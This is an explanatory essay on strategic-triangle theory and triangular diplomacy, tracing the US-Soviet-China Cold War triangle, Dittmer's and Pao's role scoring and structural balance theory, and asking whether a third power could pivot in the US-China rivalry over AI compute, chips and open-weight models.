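# Strategic triangles and triangular diplomacy as a model for three-way AI rivalry

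## The Cold War triangle and today's AI rivalry

A strategic triangle is a group of three states that all matter to one another, where relations between any two depend on each one's relations with the third. The standard case is the United States, the Soviet Union and China in the later Cold War. American and Chinese leaders had treated each other as enemies for more than twenty years when President Richard Nixon flew to Beijing in February 1972 to meet Mao Zedong, the leader of Communist China. From then on, Soviet leaders had to consider that their two adversaries might work together. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger practised what became known as triangular diplomacy. In 1981 the political scientist Lowell Dittmer used the case to develop a general theory of how three states behave when each watches what the other two do together.

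In 1972, China, as a third power, changed the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. Today's leading rivals are the United States and China, and much of their rivalry concerns artificial intelligence. Could a third power change this contest as China changed the earlier one?

### Alignment, polarity and détente

An alliance is a formal association between states, normally based on a treaty, that concerns when its members will use military force and against whom. Alignment is broader. Two states are aligned when each expects the other's support and adjusts its policy to the other's, whether or not they have signed anything. *Alignment as a process*, a study of relations between China and Russia, treats alignment as something partners keep readjusting as their expectations of support and willingness to coordinate rise and fall. The distinction is useful for understanding the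 Cold War because the United States and Communist China drew closer in the 1970s without an alliance, and China and the Soviet Union still had an alliance treaty years after they had stopped behaving as allies.

Polarity is the number of leading powers in the international system. McGlinchey, Mathur and Acharya (2022) set out the usual categories in *Introducing Bipolarity, Tripolarity, Unipolarity, Multipolarity and Multiplexity*. A bipolar system has two dominant powers, as the Cold War did with the United States and the Soviet Union. A unipolar system has one, which is how many people described the world after the Soviet collapse. A multipolar system has several, as has been normal for most of history. In a tripolar system, three states stand clearly above all others. Some writers expect this if Russia or another rising power joins the United States and China at the top.

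One test of whether a state is a pole, rather than merely important, is whether it can decide a contest by picking a side. In Queen Mary University of London's *The return of major power war*, the United States passes this test for both world wars, since its entry made the difference between victory and defeat for Germany. After 1945, no state outside the two superpowers could tip the balance in that way. China in 1972 therefore fails the test, even though its change of position so occupied Washington and Moscow. It seems safer to say that the world still had two poles, and that a third state had come to matter to both, than to call the later Cold War tripolar, as some writers do.

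Détente, from the French for "relaxation", is an easing of tension between states that remain rivals. In *Détente*, the historian Siegelbaum dates the Cold War's main period of détente from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s. Its best-known results were SALT I, a 1972 Soviet-American agreement to limit nuclear arms, and the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states recognised Europe's post-war borders. Soviet leaders wanted formal acceptance as the military equals of the West. American leaders, worn down by the war in Vietnam, wanted a broad settlement with Moscow, and from 1971 they pursued it while also "playing the China card". Détente differs from alignment in that the superpowers became less likely to fight, but neither took the other's side. It had ended by the time Soviet troops entered Afghanistan at the end of the 1970s.

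### The Sino-Soviet split, 1950–1968

Nixon could not have played the China card if China had still been the loyal Soviet ally it was in the early 1950s. In February 1950 Mao and the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin concluded a treaty of alliance, which came with a Soviet loan of $300 million. The treaty promised mutual support against attack but didn't specify what kind. By the end of the year Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea. By 1955 about 60 per cent of China's exports went to the Soviet Union.

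Relations between China and the Soviet Union began to worsen in 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev denounced the crimes of Stalin, his predecessor, who had died three years earlier, and the cult around him. Mao had modelled his rule on Stalin's, so the criticism applied to him too. Khrushchev also wanted "peaceful coexistence" with the West, meaning competition without war, which Mao considered a betrayal of world revolution. The two countries then diverged on economic policy. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to reach communism before the Soviet Union by mobilising the whole population. It ended in a famine that killed tens of millions.

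The quarrel spread from doctrine to security. In the summer of 1958, Mao rejected a Soviet proposal for a joint submarine fleet, which he saw as an attempt to control China's coast. Weeks later, without warning Moscow, he ordered the shelling of islands held by Taiwan's government. Khrushchev broke off an agreement to help China build an atomic bomb in 1959, and the following year he withdrew the Soviet experts working in China, 1,390 of them by the Chinese count. When China and India fought over their border in 1962, Khrushchev leaned towards India. Party talks in Moscow failed in July 1963, just as Soviet, American and British negotiators were completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests above ground. Mao saw the treaty as an attempt to stop China from building a bomb.

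The Vietnam War did not reconcile China and the Soviet Union. Both governments backed the Communist North, but Mao refused to act jointly with Moscow. In 1966 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told Albania's leaders that their country was China's only remaining friend. By 1968 the former allies were open enemies. When Soviet forces occupied Czechoslovakia that August to end its reforms, Beijing condemned the invasion, and Chinese leaders had reason to worry about their own long border with the Soviet Union.

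Historians disagree about which cause of the Sino-Soviet split mattered most. Xia, Mastny and colleagues (2008), in a roundtable on a book by Lorenz Lüthi, debated his view that ideology was the main cause. Sergey Radchenko, one of the reviewers, answered that ideology was the context of the split, not its cause, and that Mao's real aim was to supplant Khrushchev. Speaking about his own book in the Wilson Center's *Two Suns in the Heavens*, Radchenko put more emphasis on the "unequal treatment" that the Chinese received from Soviet leaders. *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2010), a chapter in the *Cambridge History of the Cold War*, sets out the realist explanation, based on power and interest rather than beliefs, that two great powers with divergent interests were bound to fall out and that no amount of propaganda could have prevented it.

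Whichever account is right, these causes all lay between Moscow and Beijing. From early on, American officials had tried a wedge strategy, a policy meant to divide two states that are friendly or might become so. Lüthi replied to Xia and colleagues that these officials had few opportunities and little idea how to use them. By his account, the policy had an effect only from late 1962, after the rift had occurred, when the test-ban negotiations offered a means of widening it. Two of the reviewers thought this too neat, pointing to 1959, when Khrushchev visited President Eisenhower and Mao was studying the speeches of Eisenhower's secretary of state. Lüthi granted that the two Communist governments had been arguing about the United States all along, but this does not mean that the United States caused their split. Vojtech Mastny, another reviewer, went further, arguing that when Mao began to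 reconsider his hostility to the United States, from 1969, he did so because of what the Soviet Union appeared to be doing, not because of any American action. The evidence favours Lüthi and Mastny's view that American leaders could exploit the split but did not create it.

### What states compete over in AI

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments care about them partly for military reasons. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that American forces used Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, to support operations in Iran. Governments also fear falling behind permanently. Segal argues that if AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, the gap between the leaders and everyone else could widen until no follower can close it.

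Compute, the calculating capacity needed to train and run AI models, gets more attention than any other input. It comes from large clusters of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Many heads of the leading laboratories believe in scaling laws, the idea that performance rises at a predictable rate as developers increase compute, data and model size. Other researchers doubt that this will continue indefinitely. If it does, the country with the most advanced chips, currently the United States, has a lasting advantage. According to Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had about 15 per cent.

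American governments have tried to protect this lead with export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without permission. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, report that US-led restrictions keep some of the most advanced technology out of China, including cutting-edge chips and the machines for making them. The controls cover the machines because a state that cannot buy the best chips might try to make its own.

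Talent is more evenly spread. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, although the United States attracts the most talented. AI development also requires enormous amounts of electricity for data centres, as well as funding. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, and the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year.

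Those two sums reflect a difference from the Cold War, when governments owned the missiles. In the United States, private firms own the frontier models and do not always do what the government wants. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Segal thinks there is little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, even where the interests of companies and the state diverge. A theory in which each country is a single player therefore fits China better than the United States.

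How a company releases a model also matters to other countries. Customers use a closed model over the internet, while it stays on its developer's servers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from full open source, which also includes the training data and code. Few open releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable ones, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference matters to governments mainly because of control, since the supplier of a closed model can cut a customer off, but nobody can take back weights that are already on a foreign computer.

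### The United States and China in late 2026

Segal calls the AI world bipolar, and the 2024 figures support this. The United States produced forty notable models that year, China fifteen and Europe three. Chinese developers have become more competitive since then. In September 2026 Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Chan and Castillo that the gap between American and Chinese models was "narrow and fragile".

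In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He took an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models over time, and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading public model was American, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight model was Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

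The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Both figures compare open models with closed ones. They can be used to compare the two countries only because the leading open models are currently Chinese and the leading closed ones American.

The American lead may be larger than this. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A general index can also hide a gap in one skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei competes with the Chinese laboratories and is not a neutral judge, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with a powerful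 new model that Moonshot released ten weeks later. But China could have a strong general model and still be behind in cyber capabilities.

China is surprisingly close to the United States for a country with about a fifth of its compute. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, attributes much of this to openness. Most Chinese laboratories publish their model weights and charge far less than their foreign competitors, so more people use and adapt the models, which speeds up the next round of improvement. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) adds that the United States has three frontier laboratories, while China has dozens of capable ones that take turns near the front.

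It is therefore harder to say who is ahead in AI than it was with missiles. The United States leads in compute and has the best available model, but it is less clear whose models the rest of the world will build on. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

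### The comparison with 1972

The Cold War triangle comes to mind easily because two rival powers, now the United States and China, again stand well ahead of the rest. Others, including the European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea, hope to gain an advantage in chips, data centres, energy or talent. None comes close to matching either power, but China did not match the superpowers in 1972 either, and its change of position still altered how they dealt with each other. A government with a modest AI industry and something that both powers want could well find that precedent encouraging.

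Could a third power act as a pivot between the United States and China, staying on good terms with both while they compete for its favour? And if there were three AI powers, would shifting alignments among them raise the risk of war or of a reckless race to build more powerful systems?

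## What makes three states a strategic triangle

Three states form a strategic triangle only if they meet two conditions, according to Dittmer's *The Strategic Triangle* (1981). Each player must recognise the strategic importance of all three, and the relationship between any two must depend partly on each one's relationship with the third. Dittmer called the article an elementary exercise in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He also drew on exchange theory, which the sociologists George Homans and Peter Blau had used to explain social life as a trade in benefits. He knew of no explicit attempt to apply it to relations between states, but he thought it suited them well because few institutions regulate what states do for each other.

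### When three states fail the test

A player can be important without being equal to the other two, as Dittmer notes of Cold War China in a chapter of Clark's *The Changing Dynamics of the Relations* (2011). In *Japan, China and the American Pivot*, Dittmer (2014) uses a stricter test, under which a player is essential if its "defection", meaning a change of sides, would critically shift the strategic balance. In the 1981 version, it is enough that the leaders of all three states believe this. The two versions will usually agree, but they can differ when a government overrates a country whose change of sides would make little difference.

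The same three states can pass this test in one decade and fail it in another. After the Cold War, many analysts stopped speaking of a triangle of the United States, Russia and China. They thought Russia was too weak or too dependent on the West, and China too integrated into the world economy, according to The Asan Forum's *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis*. The term came back into use as Russia and China found that they had more influence over the United States when they worked together.

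North Korea's position in the 2010s is a more doubtful case. Szalontai (2018), in *North Korea between China, Japan and the ROK, 2012–2016*, applied Dittmer's patterns to North Korea's attempts to exploit quarrels among China, Japan and South Korea. The attempts often failed because none of the three needed North Korea enough. When China or Japan fell out with South Korea, it could turn to a stronger and more attractive partner, such as Russia or the United States. It is hard to see how North Korea's choice of partner could have shifted the balance between its neighbours, so these may not have been strategic triangles by the 2014 wording.

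Three states can matter a great deal to one another without forming a triangle, if each pair conducts its business separately. *The Impact of Trump Politics on US-China-Taiwan Relations* (Narii, 2017) summarises the Taiwanese political scientist Wu Yu-Shan's account of a triangle, in which two states' relations depend partly on their own dealings in security, trade and ideology, and partly on how each gets on with the third. A state comes to see its enemy's enemy as a friend and its friend's enemy as an enemy. It normally sees its enemy's friend as an enemy too, but if that friend is powerful or seems open to persuasion, it may court the friend in the hope of breaking up the partnership.

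In Dittmer's view, the United States, China and Taiwan pass this test. Taiwan needs American support to stay out of Beijing's orbit, and Beijing needs at least American acquiescence to keep Taiwan from declaring independence. The Cold War triangle was a less certain case. In 1983 the RAND Corporation held a workshop on US policy toward the Soviet Union and China. Levin and Pollack (1984), in *Managing the Strategic Triangle*, report that participants differed considerably on whether the concept was useful to planners. They broadly agreed that Washington had to treat its policy toward each Communist power as basically bilateral, and that too much manipulation could easily backfire. A government that followed this advice strictly would be managing two separate rivalries instead of a triangle.

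A state may also be unable to respond to the others. In 2014 Dittmer added that the players must be sovereign and rational, meaning free enough of alliance commitments and ideological dogma to change course when that would benefit them. China in the early 1950s barely met this condition. Its leaders had copied the Soviet model "root and branch" and accepted Moscow's leadership of world communism, so probably no American offer could have changed their course.

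### Four patterns, six roles

Dittmer labels each of the three relationships amity (+) if it is friendly on balance and enmity (−) if it is hostile on balance. This makes eight possible combinations. Many differ only in which state holds which position, and grouping those together leaves four patterns.

| Pattern | Signs | Roles | Ways to assign the roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ménage à trois | +++ | three friends | 1 |
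| Romantic triangle | ++− | one pivot, two wings | 3 |
| Stable marriage | +−− | two partners, one outcast | 3 |
| Unit-veto | −−− | three foes | 1 |

Szalontai's account of Northeast Asia includes examples of most of them. The alliance between the United States and South Korea was a stable marriage, with North Korea as the outcast. Before 1965 the United States was also the pivot of a romantic triangle, because it cooperated with South Korea and Japan while they were at odds with each other. In 1965 Washington helped them reconcile, and the three became a ménage à trois. China and North Korea condemned the change.

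Unit-veto is rarer. China and the two Koreas came close to it in February 2016, when the Koreas were at odds and a Chinese vice foreign minister rebuked both, the North for launching a satellite and the South for considering an American missile defence system. But China still had an alliance treaty with North Korea, so even this example is imperfect.

Later authors disagree about who devised which part of this scheme. Narii credits Dittmer with all four patterns and all six roles, citing his 1981 article and his 1987 review, "The Strategic Triangle: A Critical Review". Ho and Liu (2007), in *Taiwan's Alternative Counterplots For Present Taiwan-U.S.-China Triangle Relations*, credit the four patterns to the 1987 review and the six role names to a 1997 book by Wu.

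Dittmer's own writing mostly supports Ho and Liu. The 1981 article names three patterns, both in its abstract and in the passage Szalontai quotes, and that passage already has a "pivot" player and two "wing" players. Neither mentions unit-veto, so that pattern probably dates from 1987. Dittmer was still writing "spouse" and "pariah" in 2014, where most others write "partner" and "outcast". Dittmer therefore probably coined "pivot" and "wing", and Wu added the other names.

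### The rules of play

In 1981 Dittmer held that each pattern has its own rules of rational play. His 2014 paper derives those rules from a single aim, to have as many friendly relationships and as few hostile ones as possible. A player therefore wants good relations with both of the others or, failing that, with one, and in any case tries not to have both as enemies.

This makes the ménage à trois the best pattern for the group, followed by the romantic triangle, the stable marriage and unit-veto. But Dittmer ranks the pivot as the best role for an individual player, followed by the partner in a marriage and the friend in a ménage, with the outcast last. His reason is that a player's satisfaction depends partly on how dissatisfied the others are. A pivot and a friend each have two friendly relationships, and the pivot is better off only because the other two players are quarrelling.

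Ranking a partner above a friend is harder to reconcile with Dittmer's rule that a player prefers good relations with both of the others. A partner has one friend and one enemy, while a friend has no enemies. The ranking makes sense only if a rival's isolation is worth more to a player than its friendship. Later writers who assigned numerical values to the roles had to settle this point.

A player's best strategy depends on its role. A pivot should stay friends with both wings and play them off against each other, because each will concede more out of jealousy of the other. It must also mediate between them, since their quarrel could turn into a war. A wing has to court the pivot, but it can also make peace with the other wing, which would end the pivot's advantage. In a ménage à trois, where all three are friends, each player has a reason to maintain both relationships but is also tempted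 to become the pivot by setting the other two against each other.

Ho and Liu describe two ways for an outcast to improve its position. It can win over one of the partners, which turns the marriage into a romantic triangle with that partner as pivot and the outcast as a wing. Or it can drive the partners apart, so that all three become foes. Ho and Liu regarded Taiwan as the outcast of 2005 and advised against trying to divide the United States and China. A small state would find this hard to do, and the two great powers might turn on it together if they discovered the scheme.

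In a unit-veto triangle, any two foes that reconcile become partners and leave the third as an outcast. Each player therefore has a reason to make peace, and some reason to do so before the other two do.

### Commitments and crises

Dittmer argued in 1981 that patterns last, even though every player is trying to improve its role, because players try to freeze them by committing themselves to a treaty or a common ideology. Crises test these commitments from time to time, and the pattern changes when a commitment fails. In his later paper, he describes an alliance as a stable marriage with a formal document. How far the partners honour it depends on their values, ambitions, interests and fears.

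China and the Soviet Union shared a treaty and an ideology. The ideology held them together at first, but it also made disagreement more dangerous. Every policy had to be correct for both countries and for world revolution, so if one took a separate path, the other took it as a rebuke. Mao also used crises to expose his ally's failings. He provoked a confrontation over Taiwan in 1958, in Dittmer's reading to show publicly how reluctant Khrushchev was to support him. In 1962 he timed his attack on India to coincide with the Cuban missile crisis, and afterwards mocked Khrushchev as reckless and cowardly. The treaty nevertheless ran until its scheduled end in 1980.

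Japan's alliance with the United States survived its own tests. Crowds in Japan protested fiercely against renewing it in 1960. Nixon's trip to Beijing in 1972 stunned the Japanese government, which recognised Communist China that year but kept the alliance. Dittmer attributes the difference partly to power, since Japan was much weaker than the United States and had more to lose by leaving, and partly to culture. He argues that Chinese leaders cared most about equality and Japanese leaders about loyalty. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from the theory of the triangle, which identifies when a pattern might break but not which commitments will hold.

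In 2014 Dittmer added another cause of change, uneven growth. A state that grows faster than the other two becomes a more attractive partner and a more formidable enemy, so each of the others has a reason to side with it before the other does. If they cannot agree terms with the rising state, they may combine against it. This explanation is compatible with almost any outcome, and it explains little about the Sino-Soviet split, which Dittmer thought had little to do with one power overtaking another.

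The four patterns roughly follow the course of American, Soviet and Chinese relations from 1949 to 1980. In the 1950s China and the Soviet Union were partners and the United States was the outcast. *The Strategic Triangle* (Shen 1989) recounts how, after the split, the two former partners each turned their side of the border into a huge military camp. Neither had reconciled with Washington, so for much of the 1960s all three relationships were hostile. None of the three patterns in Dittmer's 1981 abstract fits those years, which may be one reason the list grew to four.

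In the 1970s the United States became the pivot of a romantic triangle, the theory's best-known case. By the end of the decade détente was failing, and American policymakers had come to rely on Chinese help in containing the Soviet Union, according to *The collapsing triangle*, a study of the two superpowers' China policies. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, suggested that the Americans could monitor Soviet missile tests from Chinese territory. By 1980 the pattern looked more like a marriage between Washington and Beijing, with Moscow as the outcast. Dittmer's 2014 paper nevertheless describes a romantic triangle in the last two decades of the Cold War. Both descriptions are defensible, which is a problem for the definition.

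### Can a plus or a minus describe a relationship?

Ho and Liu object that classing every relationship as either plus or minus is too crude. When the United States is the pivot between China and Taiwan, both of its relationships count as a plus, although they are not equally friendly. Dittmer concedes that this is a simplification but considers it a necessary one, and says that defence planners, banks and political risk insurers routinely do the same. The comparison is only partly convincing. A bank must eventually lend or refuse, but an insurer can also charge more for a worse risk, and the theory has no similar way to show how friendly or hostile a relationship is.

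The best-known example of a romantic triangle depends on how one reads the plus and minus signs. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed nuclear missiles at each other even during détente, so it is hard to call their relationship friendly. Dittmer avoids this problem by describing the romantic triangle in relative terms. Washington was the pivot because it had better relations with Moscow and with Beijing than they had with each other. That is true, and probably what mattered most in practice. But if a plus only means "better than the relationship between the other two", a state could be the pivot between two countries that both regard it as an enemy.

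Narii makes the related complaint that neither Dittmer nor later authors state a test for telling a plus from a minus. In practice, scholars of the Taiwan triangle take the basic dispute as given and look for a change of leader, an agreement on something important, a new policy, or a rise or fall in contacts. They therefore count relations between China and Taiwan as hostile under Taiwan's president Chen Shui-bian, who favoured independence, and as friendly after his party lost power in 2008. This method is the best available defence against the complaint, and it is reasonable when the change is large.

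It works less well where the change is small. Ho and Liu found nine successive arrangements of the Taiwan triangle between May 1999 and 2005, two of them only two months apart. States rarely realign that quickly, so the signs probably reflected the diplomatic mood. Scholars also classify the same events differently. For 2004 and 2005, Ho and Liu see a marriage between the United States and China, with Taiwan as the friendless outcast. In his chapter for Clark, Dittmer sees a romantic triangle in which the United States, as pivot, leaned towards Beijing but remained Taiwan's friend and still sold it arms.

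The theory also treats each state as a single player. Dittmer defended this choice in a note to the 1981 article. He wrote that he was studying the logic of the patterns, and that a state's reasons for following or ignoring that logic did not affect whether it was valid. He acknowledged that one can break a foreign policy down into pressure groups and bureaucratic interests, just as one can psychoanalyse an individual decision-maker.

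This is a sound defence of the logic, but it's less help in predicting what a government will do next. In his 2011 chapter, Dittmer himself describes American presidents trying to preserve close ties with Beijing after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, while Congress questioned the whole policy. In the same volume, Wu suggests as a compromise that domestic politics matters more at some times than at others. Taiwan's Nationalist Party courts the average voter during election campaigns, but between elections a government in Taipei is more likely to follow the policy that suits its place in the triangle.

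Some states trade heavily with each other while arming against each other. Trade between China and Taiwan grew explosively from the early 1990s and, by Clark's account, kept growing through the crises of 1995 to 2008. Such a relationship is positive in trade but negative in security, so it can't be classified as simply one or the other. Dittmer argues that a pivot's role is strictly a matter of political security, not economics, so only the security relationship should count.

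He doesn't hold to this consistently. In his 2011 chapter, he argues that American interest in China shifted from strategy to economics after the Cold War, and that China's booming economy tipped the balance in Washington against Taiwan. Governments also use trade to apply political pressure. In the 2000s, for example, Beijing induced Xu Wenlong, a Taiwanese businessman with large investments on the mainland, to renounce his support for independence. If trade can be used this way, it is already part of the security relationship, and so are the advanced chips covered by American export controls.

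## Scoring the roles and ranking the patterns by stability

In his 1997 book, Wu ranked the friend above the partner, reversing Dittmer's order of those two roles. Narii explains that in Wu's ranking, a state prefers the role with more friendly relationships and, if two roles offer the same number, the one in which the other two states are enemies. This gives the order pivot, friend, partner, wing, foe, outcast.

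Two years later another Taiwanese scholar, Pao Tsung-ho, gave the roles numbers. A friendly relationship counts as +1 and a hostile one as −1. For a state X that faces two others, Y and Z, the score is

U(X) = XY + XZ − YZ

where XY stands for the relationship between X and Y, and so on. X adds its own two relationships and subtracts the one between the other two. Pao subtracts it because Y and Z might combine against X if they were friends.

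| Role | Own two relationships | Relationship between the other two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | +1, +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Friend | +1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Partner | +1, −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Wing | +1, −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Foe | −1, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Outcast | −1, −1 | +1 | −3 |

The friend and the partner get the same score. A partner lacks the friendship of the third state, which lowers its score by 2 points, but its ally lacks that friendship too, which raises the score by 2. Pao therefore values a rival's isolation exactly as much as its friendship. He also gives the wing and the foe the same score, which is harder to accept because a wing has a friend and a foe has none. These equal scores result from giving all three relationships the same weight, which Pao assumed rather than measured.

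### Pao's five indicators

In 2012 Pao used the scores to compare whole patterns. He argued that a triangle is more stable when its members have more to share and when each member's score is closer to the pivot's, because they then have less reason to compete. Narii lists five indicators that Pao used, and their values follow from the formula.

| Indicator | Ménage à trois | Romantic triangle | Stable marriage | Unit-veto |
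|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the three scores (higher is more stable) | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Combined distance from the pivot's score (lower is more stable) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Combined gaps between the players' scores (lower is more stable) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Players above zero minus players below zero (higher is more stable) | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Share of relationships that are hostile (lower is more stable) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

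Pao concluded that the ménage à trois is the most stable pattern, followed by the romantic triangle, the stable marriage and unit-veto. The ménage à trois is secure in first place because it leads or ties for the lead on every indicator.

The order of the middle two is much less secure. The romantic triangle scores better than the marriage on the total score, the distance from the pivot's score and the share of hostile relationships, but all three depend only on the number of hostile relationships, so they amount to one indicator. The two patterns tie on the gaps between players. The marriage does better on the number of satisfied players, because it has two winners and the romantic triangle has only one. If the three overlapping indicators are counted as one, the indicators don't favour either pattern.

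### Why the scores lead to three-way friendship

Under Pao's formula, a state that reconciles with an enemy changes that relationship from −1 to +1 and gains 2 points, whatever the other two relationships are. The former enemy also gains 2, and the third state loses 2. Any two hostile states therefore have a reason to reconcile, and no state has a reason to break with a friend.

Suppose all three states begin as foes. Two of them reconcile and rise from −1 to +1, while the third drops to −3 as the outcast. The outcast then reconciles with one of the partners, rising to −1 as a wing, and that partner becomes the pivot, at +3. Finally, the two wings make peace and gain 2 points each, and the pivot falls back to +1. The pivot can't prevent this, since it would lose another 2 points by breaking with one of the wings. All three states are now friends. Each would still like to be the pivot, but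 that requires the other two to quarrel, and they would lose 2 points each.

This result follows from the scoring and is not a finding about how states behave. Any formula that always rewards a state for mending its own relationships would produce the same stable pattern. In *The US–China–Taiwan Strategic Triangle under Clinton*, Tu and Tang (2001) also expected the three to move towards friendship, but only if their domestic politics are ignored.

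Pao thought history supported him. According to Ho and Liu, he traced relations among the United States, China and Taiwan from 1945 to 1998 and found that they moved from a marriage to a romantic triangle to a ménage à trois, then repeated the sequence. The second round began with the Taiwan crisis of the mid-1990s, when the United States sent aircraft carriers and China was the outcast. American and Chinese leaders then held summits in 1997 and 1998, and envoys from China and Taiwan met in October 1998.

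Ho and Liu dispute the end of this account, arguing that Pao overlooked President Clinton's "three noes" of June 1998, which ruled out American support for Taiwan's independence. In their view, China was by then the pivot, with the United States and Taiwan as its wings. Their own record for 1999 to 2005 fits Pao's account even less well. Of its nine arrangements, five were marriages, three were romantic triangles and only one was a ménage à trois, which lasted for the first half of 2003. In four of the eight changes from one arrangement to the next, a friendly pair turned hostile and no hostile pair reconciled. By Pao's formula, each state in the pair that turned hostile gave up 2 points.

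Under Pao's rule for such cases, a state may accept a lower score for a while if one of the other two is gaining too much influence over the other. Governments surely behave like this sometimes. But the rule has no threshold for "too much", so analysts can use it to explain away almost any departure from the formula.

### Structural balance theory

An older theory of three-way relationships gives a different ranking. In 1946 the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that two people tend to become friends if they feel the same way about a third person or thing, and to dislike each other if they don't. Ten years later Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary put this idea in mathematical form. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives the resulting test, which involves multiplying the signs of the three relationships. The triangle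 is balanced if the product is positive and unbalanced if it is negative.

The ménage à trois (+++) and the stable marriage (+−−) are balanced. The romantic triangle (++−) and the unit-veto (−−−) are unbalanced, so under the theory we should expect them to change.

*Social Balance on Networks* (Antal, Krapivsky and Redner, 2006) illustrates the strain with a divorce. Someone who stays friends with both former spouses has to listen to each complain about the other, and may find it easier to keep only one friend. In the model, an unbalanced triangle becomes balanced when one relationship changes. If all three relationships are hostile, two of the players make peace. In a romantic triangle, the wings reconcile with probability p, and otherwise the pivot loses one of its friends. If each of the three relationships is equally likely to change, p is one third, so the romantic triangle becomes a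 marriage two times out of three.

A single triangle stays as it is once it reaches balance. In a larger group, a change that settles one triangle can upset others. But if the group is finite and everybody knows everybody, it ends up either with all its members as friends or divided into two hostile camps. The second outcome is the marriage pattern on a larger scale, which is stable in that it lasts but can still be dangerous.

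Under both Pao's scoring and balance theory, a ménage à trois can last and three foes will not all stay foes. But Pao treats a marriage as a less stable stage on the way to a romantic triangle, whereas in balance theory a romantic triangle is unstable and will often turn into a marriage.

Pao's scoring and balance theory differ because they make different assumptions about whether relationships affect each other. Pao scores each relationship separately and adds the results, so a friendship is worth the same to a state even if its two friends are enemies. In balance theory, the value of a friendship depends on the other two relationships, so one multiplies the signs of all three.

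Under Pao's formula, a state in a marriage should accept an offer of friendship from the outcast, because it would become the pivot and rise from +1 to +3. Its old partner would fall to −1, but the formula gives that partner no way to retaliate. In balance theory, the old partner's resentment puts the original friendship at risk, whereas Dittmer expected jealousy to help the pivot. The formula can't show whether he was right, because that depends on how governments react.

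Ho and Liu note that Pao's scheme drew partly on balance theory, through the work of Wu and another Taiwanese scholar, Lo Chih-cheng. Wu expresses the same idea in words when he explains how a state comes to see its enemy's enemy as a friend. Pao lost that idea by adding the relationships instead of multiplying them.

### What the records of alliances and disputes show

Several research teams have tested whether states follow the rules of balance. They usually count a military alliance as a friendly relationship and an armed dispute or long-standing rivalry as a hostile one. They look at groups of three states in which every pair has a friendly or hostile relationship.

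Belaza, Hoefman and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Physics of Balance Theory*, studied triangles of countries from 1949 to 1989 using the Correlates of War, a collection of data on alliances and conflicts. Their figures imply that about 85 per cent of the triangles were all friendly, 9 per cent were marriages, 4 per cent were all hostile and 2 per cent were romantic. If the same share of friendly relationships had been distributed at random, about a quarter of the triangles would have been romantic. They also examined the parties involved in the fight against Islamic State in 2015 and the alliances that players form in the online game *EVE Online*, and found that romantic triangles made up less than 4 per cent of the total in each.

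This is good evidence against placing the romantic triangle above the marriage. Large alliances inflate the 85 per cent figure, since a single treaty among fifteen states creates 455 all-friendly triangles. But the share of all-friendly triangles did rise steadily from 1964, which fits Pao's view. Belaza and colleagues attribute the rise to détente.

A pattern can also be rare without being fragile, so it matters how triangles change over time. Oishi and Sakuwa (2020), in *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations*, followed alliances and rivalries from 1816 to 2009 and compared each year's network with copies of it with the friendly and hostile signs shuffled. Up to 1866 and again from 1942, balanced triangles were more common than chance would explain, but not clearly so in between. They also tended to last, especially after the Second World War. Structural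 balance theory predicts that unbalanced triangles will break up or become balanced, but they showed little tendency to do either.

Oishi and Sakuwa connect the two turning points with German unification and the Second World War. Unification merged a group of closely allied states into one, and after the war the Western alliance absorbed its former enemies West Germany, Italy and Japan. They think that in the years between, governments mostly dealt with each other over bilateral issues and paid less attention to third parties. If so, states behave as a triangle only in some periods.

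It may also depend on the data. *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (2024) covers 1910 to 1945, most of which falls in the gap that Oishi and Sakuwa found. It reports strong support for balance in most five-year periods and weak support only during the Second World War. The results probably differ in part because this study counts armed disputes, while Oishi and Sakuwa count long-standing rivalries, which can last for decades without any fighting.

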